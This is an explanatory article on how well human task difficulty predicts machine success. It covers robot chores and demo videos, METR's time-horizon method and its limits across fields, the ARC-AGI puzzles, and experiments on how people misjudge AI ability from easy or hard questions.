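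Warehouse picking earned the highest grade. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robotic arm, picks many kinds of items from storage and stows them in compartments. It can handle a hardback book or a bag of candy without crushing it, at close to human speed. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time, and perhaps 99.9%. When Vulcan can't handle an item, it signals for a person. It works in an area that people do not enter, and Amazon can arrange the shelves to suit it.

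Laundry folding received the middle grade. Robots from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months, and 99% met the quality standard. Clothes were harder, and Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded with 95% of T-shirts and shorts but only 75% of items such as jeans, which took them at least ten times as long as a person.

More recent robots are still best at towels. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a machine from the French company Gobano Robotics that folded white towels for 18 hours in an industrial laundry. It succeeded 99.5% of the time and worked at 68% of a person's speed. It could also detect a bad fold and try again without help.

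Furniture assembly got the lowest grade. Rivière and Denain wanted a robot to build an IKEA dressing table it had not been trained on, taking at most four times as long as a person. A robot at the University of California, Berkeley, came closest by holding the planks of a simple shelf in position while a person drove all the screws. It could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles.

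Cooking was also at the early research stage, although professional kitchens already use a robot called Zippy to cook meat. People peel and cut the ingredients for it. No general-purpose robot had made a full pasta dish or a salad, or learned a new recipe from a few demonstrations, as the task required. This standard is demanding, and a lower one might have produced a better grade. But cooking would still be hard because mistakes often can't be undone, unlike mistakes in folding a towel.

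Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain do not think this is the main obstacle, because a robot can work for 20 hours a day. But in that time, a robot that is three times slower does less than seven hours of human work, and one that is ten times slower does two. Long hours make up for slowness only in the faster robots, such as Gobano's. Speed matters less in a home, where few people would mind if the laundry took all afternoon while they were out.

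The main obstacle, in their view, is transfer, or success with objects, places or tasks that a robot was not trained on. Most demonstrations used one robot trained for one task in one setting. A warehouse can stay the same for years, but homes change as people buy new pans and move the furniture. Robot foundation models seem to help with this. In 1,800 trials with real robots and 47,000 in simulation, the Toyota Research Institute found that a foundation model did at least as well as single-task models on nearly every task. Physical Intelligence had also shown robots tidying bedrooms in new homes after learning from about 104 other homes, though the robots often failed on the first try.

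### Chores in unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 the robot maker Figure published a larger test of whether robots can apply what they have learned in new places. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in humanoid robots running its model Helix 2.5, which had no data from any of the homes. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the robots completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a version of the model that had not learned from Figure's recordings of human behavior.

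Figure's robots had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. The scoring was strict, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. A robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to get any credit for tidying. It had to pull the pillows and bedding to the top third of the bed and leave them flat. A trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials and that the evaluation was blind.

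The comparison is useful because Figure changed only one thing. Both versions had the same design and were trained on the same recordings of robots doing the three chores, but Helix 2.5 was first trained on Index, a large collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities. No evaluation task made up more than 1.9% of Index, so the gain did not come from a large number of recordings of those tasks. Robots seem able to learn something general about handling objects by watching people, which would make training data much easier to collect.

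But transfer had limits in this test. Although the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to the robots, Figure had already trained them on all three chores in other places, according to 腾讯科技. Making an unfamiliar bed doesn't show that a robot can learn to iron. A success rate of 56% is also far too low for a product, since the owner would have to check the work and often finish it.

Still, the result is a clear advance on Figure's previous model, Helix 02, which needed training data from the place where it would work. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate at a single site with half as much data on the chores. Index is growing by about 35 minutes of recordings every second. At that rate, Figure would need almost 50 years to collect the 100,000 years' worth that Goldberg estimated for language and vision models, though nobody knows whether robots need that much.

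Robots did much worse across a wider range of chores, failing at about 88% of household tasks according to Stanford's AI Index in April 2026 (Ticong, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*). Figure's result is consistent with this because Figure tested three chores that its robots had practiced.

### What demonstration videos leave out

Most people learn about robots from videos, which seldom come with figures like these. Newman thinks such videos are a poor way to judge progress. A company may have filmed a hundred attempts and released the only success. It may have arranged the room to avoid whatever the robot can't do, or used cuts and faster playback to hide mistakes and delays. Newman suggests asking which difficulties the scene might have been set up to avoid.

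In one of Figure's own videos, a robot running Helix 02 unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 actions in a row without help. It closes a drawer with its hip and lifts the dishwasher door with its foot. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that Figure published no error rate and did not disclose how many attempts it had needed.

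The missing figures matter because small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose each action succeeds 99% of the time and a single failure ruins the run. The chance of completing all 61 is then 0.99<sup>61</sup>, or about 54%. If each action succeeds 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 4%, and the company would need around 23 attempts, on average, to get one good video. A video of a successful run would look the same for both robots. The chances are higher for a robot that can recover from its mistakes, as Gobano's can, but a video of a perfect run does not show that ability either.

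Sometimes a person is controlling the robot. DeGeurin notes that somebody wearing a virtual-reality headset remotely operates Neo, a home robot, for some chores. A cleaning service from the company Tau works similarly, according to MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026). Tau is open about this and keeps its prices low because it wants the recordings to train its robots. But a viewer who saw only the robot mopping could easily think it was working by itself.

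Uncut videos are better evidence than edited ones. Figure released an uncut hour of a robot sorting packages with about 95% accuracy, roughly four times slower than a human worker. Rivière and Denain could judge the robot's speed and see how it recovered from difficulties, but the video did not show whether it could handle other kinds of package. Holson asked for uncut videos at normal speed in his first round. In the second, he still required uncut videos but dropped the speed requirement, joking that it was impossible to get robot companies to comply.

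Public competitions also make it harder to hide failures. Newman watched a few videos from the August 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games and saw both impressive feats and spectacular failures.

### Why running came before laundry

At those games, humanoid robots set sprint records but had trouble hammering nails, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026). That combination would seem very strange in a human athlete. Robots had also beaten the human records for the half-marathon and the standing high jump, Scientific American reports. They could run and do backflips before they could fold laundry fast enough to be worth the trouble, even though almost anyone can fold a towel.

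Brooks, who had argued since the 1980s for testing robots in ordinary surroundings, told Scientific American that the half-marathon robots were not really interacting with the world. A track is flat and doesn't move, so the robot mainly has to control its own body. Its makers know that body's weight and dimensions exactly, which lets the robot practice in a realistic simulation. A foot that lands a few centimeters out of place does little harm if the next step corrects it. To fold a crumpled towel, by contrast, a robot first has to find a corner.

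Rivière and Denain found the same pattern across their 14 tasks. Robots did well where the surroundings were controlled or small errors did not matter, and poorly where neither was true. They note that a robot can be 10 centimeters off course when crossing a room but not when reaching for a glass. The table below compares eight of the tasks. The grades are theirs, and the other columns are rough judgments based on their descriptions.

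| Task | For most adults | Surroundings | Small errors | Grade in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting pipes underwater | Hard | Uncontrolled | Mostly harmless | Production |
| Picking goods in a warehouse | Easy | Controlled | A person can step in | Production |
| Delivering food | Easy | Uncontrolled | Mostly harmless | Pilot |
| Folding laundry | Easy | Varied | Mostly correctable | Validated in lab |
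| Watering plants | Easy | Uncontrolled | Mostly harmless | Significant limits |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Easy | Uncontrolled | Often costly | Significant limits |
| Assembling furniture | Moderate | Varied | Often costly | Early research |
| Cooking simple meals | Moderate | Uncontrolled | Often permanent | Early research |

How hard a task is for people explains little of this. Five of the eight tasks are easy for most adults, yet their grades range from "significant limits" to "production". Only one task is hard for most adults, because it would take a trained diver, and robots already do it commercially. However, the list has few tasks that people find hard, so it is a poor test of whether human difficulty would be a useful guide over a wider range of tasks.

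Robots can do some precise tasks when their surroundings are controlled. Plugging in a flexible cable is difficult for robots because the cable twists and sags. But humanoid robots at the Chinese battery maker CATL connect cables to battery packs at human speed and succeed 99% of the time, on a production line where each pack arrives in the same position. No one had tried using a robot to connect all the cables inside an ordinary computer case, which is cramped and hard to see into.

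In a more recent experiment, also in a controlled setting, researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 to develop programs for a two-armed robot with three cameras, and the robot then ran them without the model's help. It succeeded in 221 of 240 trials across eight tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026). This complicates the argument from tacit knowledge, since an AI model could help write programs for the kind of physical tasks that earlier programmers could not program. But a fixed robot that repeats each task 30 times faces much less variety than a robot in somebody's kitchen.

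Watering plants is an exception to the pattern that forgiving tasks are easier for robots. A little spilled water does no harm, but the robots that Rivière and Denain saw poured it on the leaves and the floor. Lack of effort by developers may be part of the reason. One company had trained its robot on less than an hour of demonstrations, and there is much less money in watering plants than in moving packages.

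Driving is a more serious exception, because city streets are uncontrolled and a mistake can kill somebody. Rivière and Denain would reply that steering allows small errors, because a car can be a few centimeters to the left without hitting anything. Waymo also restricts where its cars go, which gives it some control over their surroundings. But a car also has to understand situations such as why police have stopped traffic, and room for steering errors doesn't help with that.

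## How well human difficulty predicts machine success

Epoch AI's robot tasks were too few, and mostly too easy for people, to show how well human difficulty predicts machine success. The evidence from software is much better, because researchers have timed people on well over a hundred programming tasks and run AI models on the same tasks. The models fail more often at programming tasks that take people longer. The relationship is much weaker in some other fields, and a ten-minute task in one field can be as hard for a machine as an eight-hour task in another.

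### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, developed the best-known method. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One of the longest, making a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip, takes eight hours.

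The method has three steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. METR's testers had about five years of experience on average and knew the field but not the particular project. The task's length is the average time of the attempts that succeeded.
2. Each AI model attempts each task about eight times. A program scores every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. For each model, the researchers fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the task's length.

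The curve is logistic, which means that it has the shape of a stretched S. It starts near 100% for very short tasks, falls most steeply in the middle and levels off near zero for very long ones:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β × log₂(h/t)</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and the researchers choose *h* and *β* to fit the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the predicted chance of success is one half, so *h* is the model's **50% time horizon**. The **slope**, *β*, sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

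A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. Over that period, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months.

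The curve is an example of an ability model, which assumes that success rises with one general ability and falls with a task difficulty that is the same for everyone. Exam designers have long used such models, but they usually estimate a question's difficulty from how many students get it wrong. METR instead measured difficulty by how long tasks take humans, so its method works only where human time predicts how often machines fail.

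### What the slope means

METR found an average slope of about 0.6 for software, which means that each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. The table shows the result for two models with a two-hour horizon, one with this slope and one with a nearly flat curve.

| Time a person needs | Success with slope 0.6 | Success with slope 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 92% | 58% |
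| 30 minutes | 77% | 54% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 32 hours | 8% | 42% |

With the steeper slope, the time a task takes a person helps predict whether the model will succeed, but with the flatter one it has almost no predictive value, even though the horizon is the same.

Horizons also depend on how reliable the model has to be. With a slope of 0.6, the model in the table would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues similarly measured 80% horizons that were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the curve kept its shape, the model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 36 seconds. METR does not have enough very short tasks to check this, but Epoch AI gave a similar calculation as one reason why models with hour-long horizons had not taken over most hour-long jobs.

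The horizon can differ between fields. Suppose the same model has a horizon of two hours in programming but only 2.4 minutes, 50 times shorter, in using a computer by mouse and screen. It would succeed about 23% of the time on both an eight-hour programming task and a ten-minute computer-use task, because each is about four times as long as the model's horizon in that field.

### How well human time works for software

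In METR's original study, the time people needed for a task accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate. The relationship is strong partly because the tasks varied so widely. The longest took a person about 100,000 times as long as the shortest, and almost any sensible measure of difficulty would rank a day of specialist programming as harder than recognizing a shell script.

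The relationship is weaker over parts of the range. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. It estimated each task's difficulty for machines from which models had solved it, and compared that with how long the task took people. Longer tasks were clearly harder for machines overall, but between about 2 and 30 minutes, a task that took people ten times as long was hardly any harder for a model. So a model whose time horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to five hours, though both increases are tenfold.

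Human time is also a poor guide to any single task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the task length at which it would be expected to succeed about half the time. But among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time.

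Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the models and tasks. When a model attempted a task repeatedly, its attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, whereas the usual curve implies about 60%. So a model usually either can do a particular task or can't. Human time helps predict what share of the tasks of a given length a model can do, but other features of the tasks determine which tasks those are.

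Longer tasks may be harder because they have more steps, and so are more likely to include at least one that the model can't do at all. Random slips could also make longer tasks harder, since a model can fail at any step. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that if the risk of failure were the same in every minute of human work, the success rate would halve with each additional horizon's length. A model with a two-hour horizon would then succeed at 84% of half-hour tasks but only 6% of eight-hour tasks, compared with 23% on METR's curve. But if failures were random slips, GPT-5 should have had mixed results on nearly all the tasks close to its horizon, which it did not.

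Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks than on tidier ones that took humans the same time. They scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the model is working or whether a mistake uses up something the model can't replace. Models improved at about the same rate on messy and tidy tasks, so the disadvantage did not seem to be growing.

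### Whose time, and how accurately measured?

How long a task takes a person depends on who is doing it. When METR tested people on changes to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The models' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the staff's. METR therefore compares a model with a two-hour horizon to a new employee or freelancer who has two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need only a few minutes for the same work.

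Another problem is that METR's original method used only the times of people who succeeded, so a task that most people gave up on could look as easy as one that everybody finished. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, took the failures into account, which raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one tester typically differs from another, the horizons would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' growth rate, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

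Human completion times are least certain for the longest tasks. METR (2026) reported in January that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In May it warned that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. The part of the curve most relevant to the newest models therefore depends largely on people's estimates of how long tasks would take.

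### Fields where the relationship is weak

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) extended the method to other fields, using published scores from nine existing tests. METR considered a time horizon meaningless if the slope was below 0.25. The slope for LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, was even steeper than for METR's own tasks. METR suspects that the harder problems there differ from the easier ones in more than length, for example in how clever the solution has to be. Models' results on problems in the style of the AIME, an American mathematics contest, also followed estimated human times fairly consistently.

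GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, gave a less stable result. Questions that took people longer were clearly harder for GPT-4 Turbo, but barely harder for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a model answers nearly everything correctly, few failures remain to show a pattern, and some of those may come from mistakes in the answer key. So the relationship between human time and model success can be strong one year and almost absent a year or two later, even with the same questions and people.

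The relationship was weakest for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos of under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate of decline, its accuracy would fall to 50% only on videos more than 16 hours long. METR also ran a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, on 3,000 questions labeled with the length of footage needed to answer them. Doubling that length lowered its success rate by less than one percentage point, a difference that could have been due to chance.

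But the length of a video is a poor measure of human difficulty too. A person can skip through an hour-long film and find the relevant scene in a minute or two, and a question about a long film may need no more steps than one about a short clip. METR found no ready source of data on how long people take to answer the questions in these tests. The result therefore doesn't show whether the questions that people find hard are also hard for models.

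On SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs that companies had advertised online, the success of OpenAI's o1 was not significantly related to how much each job paid. METR found this surprising, because the work resembled the software tasks where human time had predicted AI success well. However, a client may pay more because a job is urgent or valuable, so pay may not reflect difficulty.

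### Office work

The largest study outside software produced a nearly flat curve. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 12,000 examples of tasks from O\*NET, the database Schaal also used, and gave the written part of the work to 41 language models. People with experience in each occupation estimated how long the task would take and rated each response from 1 to 9. A response counted as a success if it scored at least 7, meaning a manager would accept it without changes.

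The models succeeded 60% of the time overall, and a tenfold increase in task length lowered that rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. With METR's slope of 0.6, the same increase would have lowered it from 60% to about 17%. Mertens and colleagues gave their slope per tenfold increase, but METR's is per doubling. Converted to METR's units, theirs is about 0.08, roughly a seventh of METR's slope and well below METR's minimum of 0.25.

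The slope also varied between occupations. In about half of the job families, the models' success fell significantly with task length, by 3.5 to 9.7 points for each tenfold increase. In the others, length had no statistically significant effect.

A horizon would be misleading here. The fitted curve falls to 50% at about 100 hours of human work. By METR's definition, that would be the horizon for an average of 41 models, many of them small or old, while METR's best estimate for the leading models in software at the time was a few hours. The horizon is this long almost entirely because the success rate declines so slowly as tasks get longer. The same models failed more than a third of the tasks that take people an hour or two.

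A possible explanation, according to Mertens and colleagues, is that long tasks differ in how much their steps depend on each other. In debugging a program, each step may depend on the one before, so a single mistake can ruin the result. The parts of a staff handbook are largely independent, and a weak paragraph in the middle does little harm to the rest. If more office work is like the handbook, task length should matter less there than in programming.

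The design of the study may also have flattened the curve. The raters estimated how long the tasks take humans, and random errors in those estimates make any relationship look weaker than it is. A rater may also overlook a mistake in a long document that an automatic test would catch in a long program. The researchers also used GPT-4 to remove tasks on which a language model seemed unlikely to save at least 10% of a worker's time, which probably excluded many of the hardest ones. Both explanations are probably partly right, but the study can't show how much each contributes.

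### Comparing questions one by one

Researchers can also compare the share of people who get a question wrong with how often models get it wrong. *Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* reports correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 from this kind of comparison. The economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux have made a similar comparison using school mathematics questions.

A correlation of 0.7 means that human difficulty accounts for about half of the variation in machine difficulty (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). If the correlation is 0.6, it accounts for about a third. Individual tasks can therefore still be much easier or harder for machines than human difficulty would suggest. Kwa and colleagues found a similar average correlation, 0.73, between the successes of different models on METR's tasks. Because the tasks and methods were different, this doesn't show that people and models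 are as alike as two models are.

The wide range of difficulty in METR's tasks would also raise its correlations. If a test contains both trivial and extremely difficult questions, people and models will agree on which question is harder in most pairs. Small differences in knowledge or method matter more when all the questions are of middling difficulty, so the correlation can fall sharply even with the same people and models. Nguyen and Fithian's flat region is one example.

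Item-by-item comparisons of human difficulty and machine success are scarce and mostly cover puzzles, programming and exam questions with clear answers. Companies usually publish only a model's overall score on a test, so METR had to assume, for several of the fields it compared, how steeply success falls as tasks take humans longer.

### How far horizons differ between fields

In July 2025, METR found horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes for the best models in software, science questions and mathematics contests. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where a model looks at a screen and controls a mouse and keyboard.

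Figures for OSWorld, one of the computer-use tests, show where that gap comes from. Epoch AI reports that people completed about 73% of its tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best AI system in spring 2025 completed about 42%. If every task took the median time and the slope were 0.6, that score would imply a horizon of about 80 seconds. o3's horizon in software was 110 minutes, more than 80 times as long.

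Tasks that take a person two minutes were therefore about as hard for these systems as software projects that take two or three hours. Much of the trouble seems to have been with seeing the screen and controlling the pointer. OSWorld had attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Moravec noticed a similar problem with chess pieces, though on a screen only a pointer has to move. METR was less sure that clicking was the whole problem, since models also did badly on WebArena, a test where they could read a web page's underlying text.

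METR also measured Tesla's driver-assistance system by how long the car drove between failures. That time doubled about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months for horizons in software, science and mathematics. Horizons for computer use grew about as fast as those in software but were about two years behind.

A comparison that included older machines would show even larger differences. Epoch AI describes a calculation by its co-founder Tamay Besiroglu, who estimated the horizons METR's method would have produced if the tasks had been chess. Programs would have had horizons of hours or days by the early 1990s. The calculation depends on a speculative conversion from chess ratings to thinking time, but no plausible correction would make those horizons useful for predicting what the same computers could do in an office.

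The gap for computer use has probably narrowed since 2025, but it is uncertain by how much. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best models could complete software tasks that take a person about a working week. If the gap were still 40 to 100 times, a 40-hour horizon for software tasks would mean a horizon of 24 minutes to an hour for computer use.

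OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the test, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. With a slope of 0.6, that score implies a horizon about three times as long as the typical task. The gap would therefore be less than 40-fold if a typical task takes a person more than about 20 minutes. That seems likely given that the model itself takes 40 minutes, but it is a guess until somebody times people on the tasks and fits a curve.

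### Judgment and everyday work

METR's latest update suggests that AI performance can be uneven even across tasks from the same job. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new results in November for work that matters to AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

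Meanwhile, Faisal reports that the length of checkable tasks models could complete kept doubling about every 3.6 months. Rating an argument surely takes a person less than a working week, so a researcher who knew only the human times would have expected the models to do much better at rating arguments than at the longest software tasks. The more likely explanation is the one Narayanan gave for reasoning, that developers can train models much more effectively when a program can check the answers.

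METR also found that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. Code can pass every test and still be too poorly documented or awkwardly written for a company to use.

The difference may be large in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam used horizons converted from general test scores rather than METR's direct measurements. But they agree with METR's finding on messy tasks. Ordinary work is harder for a machine than tidy, self-contained work that takes a person just as long.

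### Tests built from problems that are easy for people

Some tests seem to show that human difficulty hardly matters, because nearly anybody can do them and machines at first fail almost completely. The best known is ARC Prize's ARC-AGI series. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019. Each puzzle in that version shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The third version consists of small games without instructions, in which the player must discover the rules and the goal.

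| Version | Machines at or soon after launch | People | Later machine scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 20% in the first contest, in 2020 | About 64% on average on the harder public set | 76% for OpenAI's o3 in December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | A few percent | About 60% on average | 24% for the 2025 contest winner, 91% for the 2026 winner |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Below 1% | People can solve every game | 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 |

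People's average scores are lower than the slogan "easy for humans" suggests, because a puzzle qualified for the second version if just two people had solved it. The puzzles were easier for people than for the machines of the time, but harder for people than picking up a cup.

Each version lasted a shorter time than the one before. Machines took about five years to reach the level of ordinary people on the first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the second, in a contest whose results ARC Prize released on December 4, 2026, about 20 months after that version's launch. All the winning programs can run offline, so they did not depend on the largest commercial models. The third version lasted about six months.

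However, how long the third version lasted depends on the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra. In the standard set-up, where the model can carry forward only the notes it writes, it scored 62.7%. In the second, where the system also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories, it scored 99.9%. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since scored 100% in the second set-up.

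An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown the same effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when its earlier reasoning was preserved. People playing the game remember their recent thinking without any help. Part of what looked like a gap in reasoning was therefore a gap in memory, which the developers could close by changing two settings.

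Astra also used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. In September, the best machine thus had less difficulty than a typical person with games that had been nearly impossible for machines in March. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track what had happened.

These results are good evidence that tasks easy for people can still be hard for machines at a given date. They can't show how often this happens, because when machines caught up with one version, ARC Prize's designers looked for another kind of puzzle on which people were still ahead. Each new version will therefore start with a large gap between people and machines, even if such gaps have become rare.

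Other test designers have chosen questions that are hard for machines, whether or not people find them easy. Kwa and colleagues give two examples, HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers kept the questions that the best language models of the time got wrong. HellaSwag asks for the most sensible ending to a short description of an everyday event, and nearly all adults can answer it. Humanity's Last Exam contains specialist academic questions that few people could answer outside their own field. Both were very hard for machines when they appeared, so somebody who looked at only one of them would think either that machines fail at what people find easy or that they fail at what people find hard, depending on the test.

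## How people infer a machine's ability from human difficulty

Most people who use an AI system don't know its time horizon or test scores, and judge it by its answers to a few questions. They seem to use the same kind of ability model as METR, with one general ability and one scale of difficulty for everyone. But METR fits its curve to more than a thousand attempts by each AI system, while a user may see only one or two.

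When users have little evidence, their judgment of a machine depends a lot on which questions they happened to ask. A person who fails an easy question is probably not very able, but the same inference can be badly wrong for a machine, because a question that is easy for people may not be easy for it.

### Why easy mistakes count against people

Suppose an employer asks an easy question of 200 applicants for an accounting job, 100 able and 100 weak. If able applicants fail it 2% of the time and weak ones 30%, then 2 able applicants and 30 weak ones will fail. A wrong answer therefore lowers the chance that an applicant is able from 50% to 2 in 32, or about 6%.

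On a hard question, success is stronger evidence than failure. If able applicants fail it 60% of the time and weak ones 95%, a failure lowers the probability that an applicant is able from 50% to 39% (60 in 155), while a success raises it to 89% (40 in 45).

Now suppose the employer is choosing among AI models, half of them good and half weak. The good ones fail 18% of questions and the weak ones 40%, however hard the questions are for people. After seeing a model fail once, the employer should lower the probability that it is good only to 31% (18 in 58), whichever question it failed.

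| Result on one question | Belief that a person is able | Belief that such a machine is good |
|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy question | 6% | 31% |
| Fails a hard question | 39% | 31% |
| Passes an easy question | 58% | 58% |
| Passes a hard question | 89% | 58% |

An employer who judged machines as if they were people would underestimate a model after seeing it fail an easy question, expecting it to get about 7% of hard questions right when the correct estimate is 67%. The employer would overestimate a model after seeing it pass a hard question, expecting it to get about 95% of easy questions right when the correct estimate is 73%.

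The reasoning works for people because weak applicants fail the easy question 15 times as often as able ones, but the hard question only about 1.6 times as often. Failing the easy question therefore distinguishes the two groups much better. Failing an extremely hard question gives no information about ability if nobody can answer it. The model also relies on the assumption that the same people do best at everything, which is roughly true within school mathematics but not across accounting and poetry.

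Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, give a formula for what happens when people apply this model to a machine without knowing what the machine finds hard:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

Here λ is how much an observer projects human difficulty onto an AI model, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Suppose 10% of people fail a question, the model fails it half the time, and λ is 0.5. The observer will then assume that the model fails it 30% of the time.

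The two economists derive the formula by modeling an observer who starts with human difficulty as a first guess and corrects it with unreliable impressions of the machine. The less reliable the impressions, the closer the observer should stay to the first guess. Projection should therefore be strongest in people who know least about AI.

### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

ChatGPT passed the exam of an MBA course in operations management but miscounted the *r*'s in "strawberry", which is the best-known example of AI failing at an easy task. In Jennifer Zaino's interview *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux contrasted this mistake with AI's ability to solve some of the world's most difficult mathematics problems.

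An adult who looked carefully at the word "strawberry" and still miscounted its letters would probably have trouble reading. A language model can make the same mistake for a different reason, because it receives text as tokens. The word may arrive as two or three fragments, each represented by a number that does not spell out its letters. To count the letters, the model must have learned how each fragment is spelled. A fluent speaker who had never learned to read would have a similar problem, and nobody would conclude from it that she couldn't follow an argument.

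*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared people and models on word puzzles. Words that were harder for people tended to be moderately harder for the models too, so human difficulty was of some use as a guide. There were a few large exceptions. More than 80% of people found words such as "data", "toon" and "papa", but the models missed them more than 92% of the time, even though the words were clearly in their vocabulary.

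People are more likely to hear about the exceptions, for much the same reason that Moravec's examples are memorable. A developer can also train a model to answer one famous question, so correctly counting the r's in "strawberry" is weak evidence of a model's ability too.

### The mathematics experiment

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people expect an AI to struggle more with questions that humans find harder, in a setting where that expectation would mislead them. They collected 414 multiple-choice questions, ranging from fourth grade to high school, from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. They measured each question's human difficulty as the share of adults recruited online who got it wrong, which ranged from 0% to 92%. In August 2023 they asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, each question once.

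ChatGPT got 82% of the questions right, compared with 67% for people. It failed roughly a fifth of the questions at every level of human difficulty, including the ones almost everybody could answer. A significant part of the question set was not available online, so ChatGPT could not simply have learned those answers in training.

The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 others to predict the answers of a randomly chosen person. Neither group knew about the other, and the researchers never mentioned difficulty in the instructions. Participants tried ten questions themselves and gave the percentage chance that ChatGPT, or the other person, had answered each one correctly. Accurate predictions earned them more money.

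| | Another person | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 64% | 80% |
| Prediction for the easiest questions | about 85% | about 90% |
| Prediction for the hardest questions | about 30% | about 65% |
| Fall in prediction per 10-point rise in human difficulty | 6.6 points | 3.2 points |
| Actual success | 67% | 82% |

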